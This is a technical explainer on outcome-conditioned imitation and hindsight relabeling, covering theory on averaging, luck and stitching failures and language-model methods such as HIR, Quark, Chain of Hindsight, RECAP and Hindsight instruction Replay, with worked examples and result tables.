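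Eysenbach and colleagues give a counterexample with two equally common tasks and a continuous range of actions, in which a single round of outcome-conditioned imitation lowers returns by about 13%. They use such cases to show that the method can fail to find the best policy, can produce a policy worse than the one that collected the data, and can make the policy worse each time it is repeated. More data or a larger network would not help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect fit to unlimited data.

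The averaging step does harm when tasks share situations but need different actions there. When tasks call for similar actions, pooling their data makes the estimates more reliable, and when they take the agent to different situations, the policies never mix. In the one-move game, the harm also requires random outcomes. If A always won and B always lost, no recorded win would come from B, and the factor P(e | s, a) would remove B from the "win" policy however often B appeared in the data.

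### Undoing the average

Eysenbach and colleagues correct the problem by training a second policy, π_N(a | s), on the same data without any outcome as input. This policy learns the average. Dividing by it leaves only the effect of the action, which the method then applies to the old policy for the same command:

new policy(a | s, e) ∝ old policy(a | s, e) · π(a | s, e) / π_N(a | s)

In the game with equal commands, the ratio for "win" is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for A and 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 for B. Multiplying these ratios by the old policy's probabilities, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, gives weights of 1.62 and 0.02, so the new policy picks A 98.8% of the time. It wins 89% of its games, the same as if it had only received "win" commands. A policy that is already optimal stays optimal.

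In longer tasks, the ratio is still slightly wrong. It measures how well an action works if the average policy takes over afterwards, and that policy may be poor at the task. To prove that their method gets close to the best policy, Eysenbach and colleagues also discard any episode that would have been much more or less likely under its new command. They left this filter out of their main experiments, but in a separate test on a simulated maze it did no harm, even though it removed many examples.

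The first tests used small problems. In one with three actions and three tasks, ordinary imitation found the best policy for one task but ended up worse than it started on the other two, while the corrected method solved all three. In a navigation problem where one of two goals came up nine times as often as the other, the corrected method learned good routes to both, but ordinary imitation never learned a good route to the rarer one.

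However, the correction made almost no difference on the five robot and navigation tasks that Ghosh's team had used for GCSL, with a median improvement of 3%. Eysenbach and colleagues then changed the tasks to make averaging more harmful. The median improvement was 149% when 95% of the recorded actions were deliberately poor choices, and 62% when the goals covered only part of their usual range. They suggest that the original benchmark may be accidentally easy because its actions and goals are spread so evenly. Limited data and imperfect fitting, which the theory leaves out, probably also account for some of these gains.

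*Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (2025) combines the same two kinds of policy, one trained with goals and one trained without. The combination is guaranteed to improve on the goal-conditioned policy, and it takes little extra work because both policies are trained by ordinary imitation. According to the paper, this is only one step of improvement, whereas full reinforcement learning takes many.

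When an agent fails at its original goal, relabeling normally records what the actions achieved but discards the failure. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) keeps the relabeled goals as positive examples and adds negative feedback based on the mismatch between the outcome and the original goal.

### When every command is for success

The last column of the table reaches 90% without any correction. If the agent only ever receives the command "win", there is no other policy to average in, and each round improves on the one before. Eysenbach and colleagues show that imitation is then exactly equivalent to reward-weighted regression, an older method that imitates each action in proportion to the reward that followed. Its update is

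new policy(a | s) ∝ old policy(a | s) · Q(s, a)

Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, reach the same equivalence by keeping only recorded segments whose outcome matches the command. They add that this slows learning because far fewer segments qualify.

The losing episodes still train the policy to follow the instruction "lose", but nobody will give that instruction, so the method in effect becomes rejection sampling, which keeps only the successes. This avoids the averaging problem but gives up the extra data that made relabeling attractive.

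How much to discard depends partly on how much data there is. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on a line of squares where the agent had to learn to go far left or far right. One rule counted every square as a success for one direction or the other. A stricter rule counted only the outermost squares as successes and treated the rest as failures. The stricter rule did worse with little data, because it left too few examples, and better with plenty.

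Two papers from 2026 explain what imitating successes achieves. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that with a perfect fit it cannot lower the success rate. The size of the improvement depends on how much the choice of action matters. For a single decision,

relative improvement = (standard deviation of success rates across actions / mean success rate)²

where the current policy supplies the weights for both. In random play of the win/lose game, the success rates are 0.9 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4. The relative improvement is 0.8² = 0.64, which takes the agent from 0.5 to 0.82. For tasks with several decisions, the same expression gives a minimum improvement at each situation.

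When the actions succeed almost equally often, a round of imitation barely changes the policy. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and one round from random play raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain. Developers can detect this kind of failure without new trials by checking how much the policy changed, since a small change means little improvement.

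Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, settle what happens over many rounds, a question that Russo had left open. Under mild conditions, the policy converges to the best one that uses only actions which the initial policy had some chance of taking. For a single decision, the success rate after k rounds is

V_k = Σ π₀(a) R(a)^(k+1) / Σ π₀(a) R(a)^k

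where π₀ is the initial policy and R(a) is the success rate of action a. In the win/lose game this gives 0.5, 0.82, 0.89 and 0.90 for k from 0 to 3, as in the table. In Russo's example, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by 0.505 / 0.495, so it takes about 230 rounds before the agent picks that action 99% of the time. An action that the initial policy never takes stays at zero forever, since multiplying zero by any success rate gives zero.

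These guarantees are consistent with the counterexamples because they compare the new policy with the one that produced the data, for a single definition of success. With many commands, the policy that produced the data is the average of the agent's policies for those commands. The new policy may improve on that average and still be worse at a particular command than the agent was before.

### Crediting an action for good luck

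When outcomes depend partly on chance, outcome-conditioned imitation can train a policy to copy actions that did little to bring the outcome about. Suppose a supplier cuts its price from $52 to $49 while the purchasing agent is browsing. The instruction "find a part for less than $50" is now a true label for the run, but imitating the agent's clicks will not make the price fall again.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a gambling game. A safe action always pays 1. One of two gambles pays 1 half of the time but loses 2.5 on average, so its bad half must cost 6. If the recorded player tried all three actions equally often, two thirds of the episodes that paid exactly 1 came from the safe action and one third from this gamble. A policy that imitates those episodes gets

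2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

when someone asks it for a reward of 1. It has seen only the gambles that paid off. More data doesn't help, because the proportions stay the same.

USHER corrects a similar bias in the Q estimates of Hindsight Experience Replay. Imitation has the problem even without Q estimates because the selection happens in the data. Paster and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained policy can reliably achieve an outcome if and only if knowing that outcome would not change the odds of what the environment does next. The choice of action meets this condition, but the payment does not, because knowing that an episode paid 1 reveals that the gamble came up well.

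Their remedy, ESPER, groups episodes so that knowing an episode's group doesn't help predict the world's random events. It trains one network to assign the groups and another to predict what the world will do next, and changes the groups whenever they help with that prediction. It then labels each episode with the average reward of its group. In the win/lose game, one group would contain the games where the agent picked A, with an average reward of 0.9, and the other would contain the games where it picked B, with an average of 0.1. An agent asked for a reward of 0.9 would then always pick A.

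Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with a Decision Transformer on three games where the best possible average score was 1. ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling game, against −0.02 for the Decision Transformer; 0.99 against 0.80 on Connect Four with an unpredictable opponent; and 0.81 against 0.57 on the number puzzle 2048. CQL, which learns values from recorded data, matched ESPER on gambling but scored lower on the other two.

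A user can sometimes avoid the problem by asking for the right reward. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) shows when this is possible. In one of its examples, with numbers filled in here, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.9, while a risky action gives 1 in one case out of ten and otherwise 0. An agent asked for 1 always takes the risky action, because the safe one never gives exactly 1, and its average reward is 0.1. If asked for 0.9 instead, the agent takes the safe action.

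That fix isn't available in their next example, because the only other outcome to ask for is a loss. The example matches the win/lose game if the recorded player picked A only 10% of the time. In 100 games, A and B then produce nine wins each, so the agent learns to pick each half of the time when told to win. It wins 50% of its games, when always picking A would win 90%.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a positive result. If the user requests the best achievable total reward, the policy falls short of the best one by at most

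ε · (1/α + 3) · H²

where ε is the chance that a step goes differently than expected, α is the chance that a recorded episode earns the requested reward, and H is the number of steps. With no randomness the shortfall is zero. But if one step in 1,000 goes astray, 10% of the episodes earn the requested reward and an episode has 100 steps, the formula gives 130, which is more than the highest possible total of 100. The guarantee is therefore useful only when a task is short or almost free of randomness.

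Many benchmarks are nearly deterministic, including the usual simulated walking tasks and Atari games, as Paster and colleagues note. Štrupl and colleagues, who include inventors of upside-down reinforcement learning, offer a limited defense of the method in a 2025 analysis. They prove that it gets close to the best policy when the world is close enough to deterministic. For some random worlds, though, an arbitrarily small change in the odds can cause a large jump in how often the policy reaches its goals.

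Russo traces failures of this kind to a mismatch between the label and the real objective. In one simulation, 99 of 100 actions had widely varying rewards that averaged 0.5, and the last reliably gave a reward of about 0.9. Imitating only the episodes whose reward exceeded a fairly high threshold found the reliable action faster than weighting episodes by their reward. With a very high threshold, imitation favored the volatile actions because only their lucky episodes exceeded it, and performance fell below its starting point.

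Writing text is a favorable case because adding a token has only one possible result. If the outcome depends only on the finished text, a model that fits the relabeled data perfectly will produce only recorded answers that had the requested outcome, so every answer it gives will have that outcome too. But a perfect fit is hard to achieve, because predicting which opening lines lead to a correct proof, for example, requires much of the knowledge needed to prove the theorem. An agent that uses websites or talks to people can also get different responses to the same action, so luck can affect the outcomes in its data.

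### Joining pieces of different episodes

Even without randomness, imitation can miss a route that the data contain only in pieces. Suppose one recorded walk goes from the station through the square to the museum, and another goes from the hotel through the square to the airport. Together they show how to get from the station to the airport. Q-learning can combine them, which researchers call stitching, because the value of reaching the airport spreads back from the square to every place that leads there. Outcome-conditioned imitation has no example of this trip to learn from, because no recorded walk starts at the station and ends at the airport.

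Brandfonbrener and colleagues give theoretical and experimental evidence that policies conditioned on total reward cannot stitch in general, even with unlimited data. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with $Q$-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) describes the same failure in policies conditioned on goals. In its example, the agent should go up from its starting point to reach the goal, but the recorded episode that went up ended somewhere else. The policy associates going up with that place, so it goes right and misses the goal.

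Relying on complete episodes can also require an enormous amount of data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic task where the first move leads to one of two places. In the better place, the right action earns 1 per step, but the recorded player chose it only 10% of the time. In the worse place, the right action earns 0.5 per step, and the player chose it half the time. Most totals in the data are more common in the worse place, so asking for one of them steers the agent there. Only a total too high for the worse place would steer it correctly, and seeing one takes on the order of 10 to the power H/2 episodes of H steps each, or ten billion episodes when H is 20. Q-learning needs only enough examples of each individual step.

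An agent that keeps collecting new episodes has a better chance, since it may happen to walk from the station to the airport and can then imitate that walk. For a fixed set of recordings, *Closing the Gap* gives the policy an additional input, the probability of reaching the goal, and sets it to a high value. In the example, this steers the agent up. But that probability is a Q-value, and having to estimate it removes some of the simplicity that made imitation appealing.

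## Labeling answers as correct or wrong in the instruction

When a question has a known answer, the simplest outcome to condition on is whether the model got it right. Hindsight Instruction Relabeling (HIR) writes this outcome into the instruction. The model tries to give a correct answer, a program checks it, and if it is wrong, the instruction is changed to ask for a wrong answer. *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents HIR as the first use of hindsight relabeling on language models. HIR is different from the similarly named Hindsight instruction Replay, a 2025 method that deletes unmet requirements. HIR is now mainly of historical interest, but newer methods for language models and robots still put a judgment of the output into the prompt.

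### Goals, situations and actions in text

Zhang and colleagues split a language model's input into an instruction and a question, which lets them match each part of goal-conditioned reinforcement learning to text.

| | Robot arm | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Target position for the box | Instruction |
| Situation | Positions of the arm and the box | Question and the answer so far |
| Action | Movement of the joints | Next token |
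| Result of the action | The arm and the box move | The token joins the text |

Relabeling doesn't change the question, because the question is part of the situation. HIR's hindsight instruction is therefore less informative than the one in the purchasing example, which named a different task that the agent had done well. HIR's instruction records only that the model did the same task badly.

### One question under both labels

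Training repeats four steps:

1. Give the model a question with the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". Sample at temperature 1, which means drawing each token with the probability that the model assigns to it, so repeated attempts can differ.
2. Compare the final answer with the known one.
3. If they match, keep the instruction. Otherwise, replace it with "Generate a wrong answer to this problem".
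4. Fine-tune the model on the resulting pairs, then collect new answers.

One question in the experiments concerns three golfers. Eve finished above Amy, and Eli finished below Amy. The model must choose whether (A) Amy, (B) Eli or (C) Eve finished last, so the correct answer is (B). Suppose the model picks (A) in 30% of its attempts, (B) in 50% and (C) in 20%. Every pair with the "correct" instruction then contains (B). Of the pairs with the "wrong" instruction, 60% contain (A) and 40% contain (C). A model that fits these pairs perfectly will always pick (B) when asked for a correct answer, and will pick (A) 60% of the time and (C) 40% when asked for a wrong one.

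The model collects all its answers under the "correct" instruction. HIR therefore avoids the mixing of commands that can make repeated imitation harmful.

HIR also trains on partial answers. It picks a random point in an answer and trains the model to write the rest under the appropriate instruction, much as Hindsight Experience Replay relabels individual steps.

### Three losses and what they prevent

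A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. HIR adds up three of them. The supervised loss is the usual one for fine-tuning:

L_supervised = −log P(o | q, p*)

Here o is the answer, q is the question, and p* is the relabeled instruction. This loss makes each answer more likely under its own label. Because the label is accurate, a wrong answer is never used as an example of a correct one.

The two instructions differ in a single word, however, and a model could ignore that word. It would then give the same mixture of right and wrong answers to both requests. The contrastive loss works against this:

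L_contrastive = −Σᵢ log [ P(oᵢ | qᵢ, pᵢ) / Σₖ P(oᵢ | qₖ, pₖ) ]

The sum in the denominator runs over all the pairs in a training batch. The loss is small if an answer is much more likely under its own question and instruction than under the others in the batch. Suppose the model answered (C) to the golf question, and the batch contains that question under both instructions. If (C) has a probability of 0.4 under "wrong" and 0.2 under "correct", the fraction is 0.4 / 0.6 and the loss is 0.41. If the probability under "correct" falls to 0.05, the loss drops to 0.12. Training on a wrong answer can therefore directly make that answer less likely when someone asks for a correct one, which the supervised loss does not do directly.

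The entropy loss is the sum of P log P over the model's outputs, and it is lowest when the probabilities are spread evenly. Minimizing it keeps the model from settling on one answer too early. If every attempt at the golf question gave (C), the model would never be trained on the correct answer, (B).

The total is

L = L_supervised + α · L_contrastive + β · L_entropy

with α at 1 and β at 0.001. Zhang and colleagues also use label smoothing, a common safeguard against overconfidence. Instead of training toward a probability of 100% for each recorded token, they train toward about 80% and spread the rest over the vocabulary.

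### Results on twelve reasoning tasks

The main experiments used FLAN-T5-large, a language model from Google with under a billion parameters, and 12 tasks from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models. Ten tasks were multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 80% of each task's questions and tested it on the rest.

The researchers compared HIR with two methods that use the same check of the final answer. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Final-Answer RL is a form of rejection sampling, also known as filtered imitation. For reference, they also fine-tuned the model on the known answers, which gives it more information than the other methods do. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six of the tasks and the average for all 12.

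| Task | Untrained | PPO | Filtered imitation | HIR | Known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking five shuffled objects | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 | 61.2 | 17.0 |
| Tracking seven shuffled objects | 6.6 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 42.6 | 13.4 |
| Naming geometric shapes | 9.7 | 11.0 | 66.7 | 90.3 | 90.0 |
| Ordering five objects by logic | 44.0 | 44.0 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 61.0 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 46.7 | 50.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
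| Sorting words | 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 24.7 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 27 | 35 | 56 | 68 | 64 |

HIR beat filtered imitation on nine tasks, tied on two and lost on one. Its average lead was 11.5 points, but 57% of that came from two object-tracking tasks, and without them the average falls to 6 points. On those two tasks, every method except HIR scored below random guessing, which would get 20% with five options and 14% with seven.

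The comparison with PPO is weak evidence. The researchers chose PPO's settings by trying 16 combinations on a single task, and trained only two of the model's layers. They concede that its performance was still unsatisfactory.

HIR's scores also varied in ways that are hard to explain. A smaller version of FLAN-T5 scored 68.3% on tracking seven objects, well above the larger model's 42.6%, but only 36.8% on tracking five. One would expect the smaller model to score lower than the larger one, and any model to score lower on seven objects than on five. The paper reports one score per task, with no range across training runs, so some of HIR's lead may be chance.

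Zhang and colleagues ran ablations on three tasks, removing one component at a time, and the results support the same conclusion. The last row of the table below repeats the filtered imitation results for comparison.

| | Geometric shapes | Tracking three objects | Ordering three objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HIR | 90.3 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| Without partial answers | 86.1 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| Without the entropy loss | 47.2 | 100.0 | 48.3 |
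| Without label smoothing | 84.7 | 100.0 | 23.3 |
| Filtered imitation | 66.7 | 90.0 | 86.7 |

On the task of ordering three objects, removing label smoothing, a form of regularization, cut the score from 91.7% to 23.3%, below the untrained model's 33.3%. HIR led filtered imitation by only five points on this task, so regularization had a much larger effect than the choice between the two methods.

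### Do the wrong answers teach anything?

Zhang and colleagues attribute HIR's advantage over filtered imitation to its use of failures. This explanation is less obvious under the theory of outcome-conditioned imitation. In the golf example, (B) is the only answer labeled correct, so deleting every pair with (A) or (C) would not change how a perfectly fitted model responds to a request for a correct answer.

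So if the wrong answers help, they must help through something the theory leaves out. The following is inference from the theory and HIR's formulas, because the paper doesn't test it.

The first possibility is that practice with one label could improve answers under the other, because the same network handles both. To predict that a wrong answer to the golf question will be (A) or (C) but never (B), the model has to work out that Eli finished last, and it needs the same skill to answer correctly. This would help most when correct answers are rare. The untrained model got only 16% of the five-object questions right, so at first filtered imitation would discard about five out of six answers.

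The contrastive loss works more directly. If the model only ever answers (A) or (C), it has no correct example for that question, but the loss can still make both answers less likely under the "correct" instruction, which shifts probability to (B), the only remaining option. Elimination helps far less with free-form answers, because ruling out one mistake leaves countless others. On the two free-form tasks, HIR beat filtered imitation at counting objects (65.0% to 56.7%) but tied with it at sorting words.

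HIR probably succeeded on the object-tracking tasks because of how it trains, for example its repeated sampling, regularization or contrastive loss, and not mainly because wrong answers gave it extra information. Training on the known answers already provides that information, because if (B) is right, every other option is wrong. The model trained that way still failed to learn either task.

The paper's appendix describes filtered imitation as the same code with the wrong answers removed, and gives one list of settings for both methods, including the contrastive loss. If the baseline did use that loss, comparing the two methods' scores shows how much the wrong answers add overall, but not which of these explanations is right. The missing ablation, with both labels but no contrastive loss, could separate them. If that run did no better than filtered imitation, the model would have learned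 nothing useful from relabeling alone.

### Grades instead of two labels

A label can also indicate how good an output is. A year before HIR, *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) trained language models on their own outputs with a grade in front of the prompt. Each grade in Quark is a special token whose meaning the model learns during training, so HIR's claim to be first depends on its use of instructions in ordinary words.

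Quark samples text from the model, scores it and sorts everything collected so far into equal groups by score. The experiments on offensive language used five groups and took scores from Perspective, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is. The model trains on all five groups, each labeled with its own grade, while a penalty keeps it close to the original model. Quark always prompts the model with the top grade when collecting new text.

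The original GPT-2 model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of prompts that tend to provoke offensive text. Quark reduced this to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO, and the text remained almost as fluent as before.

Lu and colleagues also tested what happens without the lower grades. The toxicity figures below are the average score of the most toxic of 25 continuations. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to a larger language model, so a high value suggests less fluent text.

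| Grade used for sampling | Groups used for training | Toxicity | Perplexity | Variety of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | All five | 0.194 | 12.7 | 0.79 |
| Top | Only the best | 0.115 | 21.9 | 0.43 |
| Random | All five | 0.286 | 12.4 | not compared here |

Training only on the best group made the text less toxic, but also less fluent and much more repetitive. The researchers suspect that the model overfitted to a small set of examples. The lower-graded text thus helped preserve the model's other abilities, rather than helping it avoid toxicity. This effect doesn't appear in a theory that assumes unlimited data. However, when the researchers trained on the best group without any grade in the prompt, toxicity was 0.263, which complicates this reading. A grade that never changes carries no information, so it is unclear why removing it made such a difference.

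The run with random grades illustrates the averaging problem. The model collected text under all five grades instead of only the top one, and it improved much less, as imitation theory would predict.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) applied the labels earlier, during pretraining, when a model first learns language from a large body of text. People, rather than the model, had written the documents and code in that text, so this is relabeling only in a broad sense. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, then had them generate text after the "good" marker.

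The aims were to avoid offensive language, personal information and badly formatted Python code. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with labels. Filtering out low-scoring documents also worked well, and did best on code formatting. But for personal information and code, filtering reduced general ability more than any other method, as measured by how far the model's predictions differed from those of a much stronger model.

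This supports keeping bad examples more strongly than HIR's experiments do. A model can still learn grammar and vocabulary from an insulting sentence, and code with untidy spacing may still solve a problem. The label lets the model learn from such examples without adopting their faults. However, the filter removed whole documents while the labels applied to single sentences or lines, so labels may have done better partly because they were more precise. On HumanEval, a test of programming ability, filtering matched or beat labeling.

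### Showing a bad answer next to a good one

*Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2024) puts two answers into one training example. An example might contain a request to explain neural networks to a child, followed by one answer marked as bad and another marked as good. Liu et al. train the model to predict the answers but not the words of the feedback. The model can see the bad answer when it writes the good one and learn what distinguishes them. They describe HIR as the special case of a chain with only one answer.

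With this method, the model can do well by copying, because the good and bad answers are often very similar. The researchers hide up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random to discourage this.

Chain of Hindsight used existing human ratings of summaries, dialogues and answers to questions to train models such as the six-billion-parameter GPT-J on chains of labeled answers. In a test of summaries from different models, 75 people preferred this method to fine-tuning on good answers alone by 44.0% to 28.2%, averaged over accuracy, coherence and coverage, with the rest tied. They also preferred it to training with a single label per answer, by 42.3% to 29.6%. The leads of 15.8 and 12.7 points suggest that single labels improve a little on fine-tuning with good answers alone, and that comparing answers adds more.

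The benefit depended on model size, and smaller models did slightly worse with the chain than with ordinary fine-tuning. More detailed wording in the feedback made little difference. In 74% of comparisons, people saw no difference between summaries from models trained with and without the more detailed wording.

### Feedback in words

A grade leaves out most of what a reviewer might say. Two essays can both deserve 8 out of 10, one correct but repetitive and the other concise but full of typing errors. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, therefore put the written feedback into the prompt. During training, the model learns to produce an answer given the feedback that answer received. Afterwards, the user supplies the feedback they want the answer to deserve, such as that it is correct and clear.

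As in other outcome-conditioned imitation, a perfectly fitted model weights each answer's original probability by the chance that the answer would earn the requested feedback. The model may also be able to combine comments it has seen separately. If one answer was correct but slow and another was fast but wrong, asking for correct and fast code might work even though no recorded answer was both.

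In the experiments, Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, answered each mathematics problem eight times. The researchers kept one right and one wrong answer per problem, and GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote the feedback. The researchers dropped problems whose eight answers were all right or all wrong, so this first stage excludes the hardest problems, where learning from failure would be most valuable.

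| Training | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| None | 27.0% |
| Feedback in the prompt, recorded answers only | 28.8% |
| Filtered imitation, recorded answers only | 30.4% |
| GRPO | 38.4% |
| Feedback in the prompt, then new answers | 38.7% |

When trained on recorded answers, the feedback method did slightly worse than filtered imitation. Luo and colleagues attribute this to noise, since their method trains on all the answers. Its score rose by ten points once the model began generating new answers conditioned on positive feedback and training on new feedback about them. The method then matched GRPO, which used scores from the same GPT-5-nano.

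The model learned to use the feedback. On a set of 500 competition problems, it scored 68.5% with a fully positive comment in the prompt and 17.1% with a fully negative one. Filtered imitation scored 69.2% on the same problems. Training on wrong answers taught the model to give wrong answers when prompted for them, but neither improved nor worsened its answers when prompted for correct ones, which is close to what the theory predicts.

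Asking for several qualities at once can cause problems over repeated rounds of training. When the desired feedback included praise for being concise, the model wrote shorter answers, received comments that they were concise, and trained on them, so its answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. The researchers solved this by removing comments about length from the requests.

Feedback quality matters too. Casual comments in the style of ordinary users gave a score 2.5 points lower than those in the style of professional reviewers. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training with written feedback, notes the advantage of keeping the whole comment instead of reducing it to a number, but warns that models may also learn to follow incorrect criticism.

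### Labeling single actions

HIR gives a whole answer one label, although a failed attempt can contain many good steps. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence train robots to follow commands such as "make me an espresso". Their method, RECAP, instead labels each short stretch of movement, keeping the command and adding either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative".

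The advantage measures how much better things went than expected. A separate network, the value function V, looks at the camera images and predicts the total reward still to come. The robot loses one point per time step until it succeeds, and a large number of points if it fails. For N steps from time t, the advantage is

A = r_t + … + r_(t+N−1) + V(o_(t+N)) − V(o_t)

where r stands for rewards and o for what the robot observes. Suppose V predicts that folding a shirt will take another 60 steps, and ten steps later it predicts another 40. The advantage is −10 − 40 + 60 = 10, because the robot has saved ten steps. If the later prediction were 55, the advantage would be −5. RECAP compares this number with a threshold for the task to choose the label. A good grasp can therefore earn a positive label even if the robot later drops the shirt.

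The researchers train on all the data, including human demonstrations and failed attempts, and then run the robot with the positive label. When a person takes over to correct the robot, those actions always count as positive. In some training examples they leave the label out, so that the same network also learns the average behavior. This allows them to strengthen the effect of the label:

new policy(a | o) ∝ π(a | o) · [π(a | o, positive) / π(a | o)]^β

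Eysenbach and colleagues used the same ratio to undo averaging. When β is 1, the formula reduces to following the positive label, as the team did in most experiments. Higher values of β can push the robot toward extreme movements.

After practice on the real tasks, the robots completed more than twice as many espressos and varied laundry items per hour as a version whose training stopped after the demonstrations. They also failed about half as often. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt so that the collar faced up, starting from a position that often led to mistakes. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

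Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with PPO and with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates good actions strongly and bad ones hardly at all. Trained on the same robot data, both folded far fewer clothes per hour than RECAP. This supports keeping bad actions under an accurate label instead of nearly discarding them. But the comparison is confounded, because the weighted method started from a model previously trained without advantage labels.

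The quality of these labels depends on the value function that produces them. *ALIGN* (2026) separates the problem of choosing a label for a stretch of movement from the problem of feeding that label into the part of the network that produces actions. It predicts the label directly, whereas RECAP estimates a continuous score and applies a threshold.

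## New goals computed by a checker: constraints, sums, programs and proofs

HIR's relabeling records only that an answer was wrong. For some tasks, a program can work out what the output achieved and write that into the hindsight instruction. An answer that breaks one requirement may meet the others, and a program that prints the wrong number is a correct program for printing that number. The relabeler is then a test, an interpreter or a proof checker. It takes little compute and is rarely wrong, but a goal that accurately describes the output can still be useless or misleading.

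### Deleting the requirements that an answer missed

Hindsight instruction Replay applies this idea to requests with several requirements. Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one behind HIR, published it in December 2025 and presented it at ICML 2026. They treat an instruction as a task plus a list of constraints. Code checks the exactly defined constraints, such as length or format, and a judge model, DeepSeek-V3.1, checks those about style or coherence. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise.

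Suppose the task is to describe a coffee grinder for a shop's website in at most 60 words, without exclamation marks and in a formal tone. The model writes 54 chatty words with no exclamation marks. The answer passes the code checks for length and punctuation, but the judge rejects its tone, so it gets a reward of 0. The relabeler then deletes the request for a formal tone. The same answer gets a reward of 1 under the shorter instruction, and the model trains on both instruction-answer pairs.

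The two pairs differ only in the deleted constraint, so together they locate the mistake. Training makes the answer more likely under the shorter instruction and less likely under the original one. The model can do both only if its choice of words depends on whether the request mentions a formal tone. Zhang and colleagues describe this as learning a preference between instructions as well as between answers. Ordinary reinforcement learning compares good and bad answers to one instruction, while replay also compares two instructions for one answer, much as HIR's contrastive loss does. In their formula, the replay part of training increases

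α · π(y | q′) − β · π(y | q)

where y is the replayed answer, q is the original instruction, q′ is the hindsight instruction, and the rewards determine the positive weights α and β. The proof simplifies the training method, but the signs follow directly from the rewards of 1 and 0.

Deleting the constraints that an answer failed to meet can leave the model with no successful examples of them. If the model never writes formally, every hindsight instruction omits the request for a formal tone, and the model learns only that chatty answers are wrong when the request asks for formality. Failing in different ways helps fill this gap. Another attempt might be formal but run to 75 words, and its hindsight instruction would keep the tone and drop the word limit. Together with the chatty attempt, it would give the model a successful example of each of the three constraints, but not of all three at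 once.

*Experience is the Best Teacher* (2026) uses failures in the opposite way. Its method shows the model a failed answer and the criteria it missed, so the next attempt can aim for them. This keeps the difficult constraint in the task, but it produces a success only if the model can meet the constraint once reminded of it.

### Choosing which failures to replay

The model writes six answers to each instruction, and the method replays two of the failures. It picks those with the highest score

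F(y) = F_div(y) + λ · F_int(y)

F_div measures how uncertain the model was while writing, by summing the entropy of its predictions over all the tokens in the answer. F_int is the share of constraints that the answer meets. The weight λ starts at 2 and grows by 5% with each training step, so it reaches about 23 after 50 steps and 263 after 100.

Early in training, the score therefore depends almost entirely on uncertainty. With λ at 2, meeting the constraints can add at most 2 to the score, whereas a 200-token answer with an average entropy of 0.3 gets 60 from F_div. The formula also favors long answers, because it adds up entropy instead of averaging it. By step 100, meeting two of three constraints instead of one adds 88 to the score. Zhang and colleagues reason that uncertain answers help the model explore at first, but that it should later focus on answers that come close to fulfilling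 the whole request.

### Correcting for the change of instruction

The model wrote the replayed answer in response to the original instruction, but training treats it as a response to the shorter one. Zhang and colleagues correct for this with an importance ratio for each token:

ratio = π_new(token | q′, earlier tokens) / π_old(token | q, earlier tokens)

π_old is the policy that wrote the answer, and π_new is the policy in training. Without replay, both policies get the same instruction, so the ratio starts at 1 and moves away only as the policy changes. Replay changes the instruction, so the ratio can be far from 1 immediately. For example, if "just" had a probability of 2% when the instruction required a formal tone, and has 5% without that requirement, the ratio is 2.5.

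Training then multiplies the ratio by the token's advantage, which is positive for the replayed pair. To prevent overly large updates, a rule called clipping stops training from making a token more likely once its ratio exceeds a limit, commonly 1.2. The word "just" is already past the limit, so the replayed pair has no further effect on it. A word that is equally likely under both instructions has a ratio of 1 and still becomes more likely. According to Zhang and colleagues, replay clips more tokens than ordinary training but learns faster, and most of the clipped tokens are connecting words that carry little information.

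The correction is approximate because it adjusts the probability of each token given the earlier tokens, but the model also generated those earlier tokens under the original instruction.

### How much replay helps

Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on 16,969 instructions with about seven constraints each. They compared replay with reinforcement learning under the all-or-nothing reward and under partial credit. Each score below is the percentage of test instructions whose answer met every constraint.

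| Model and test | Untrained | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit | Replay of random failures | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 79.9 | 83.6 |
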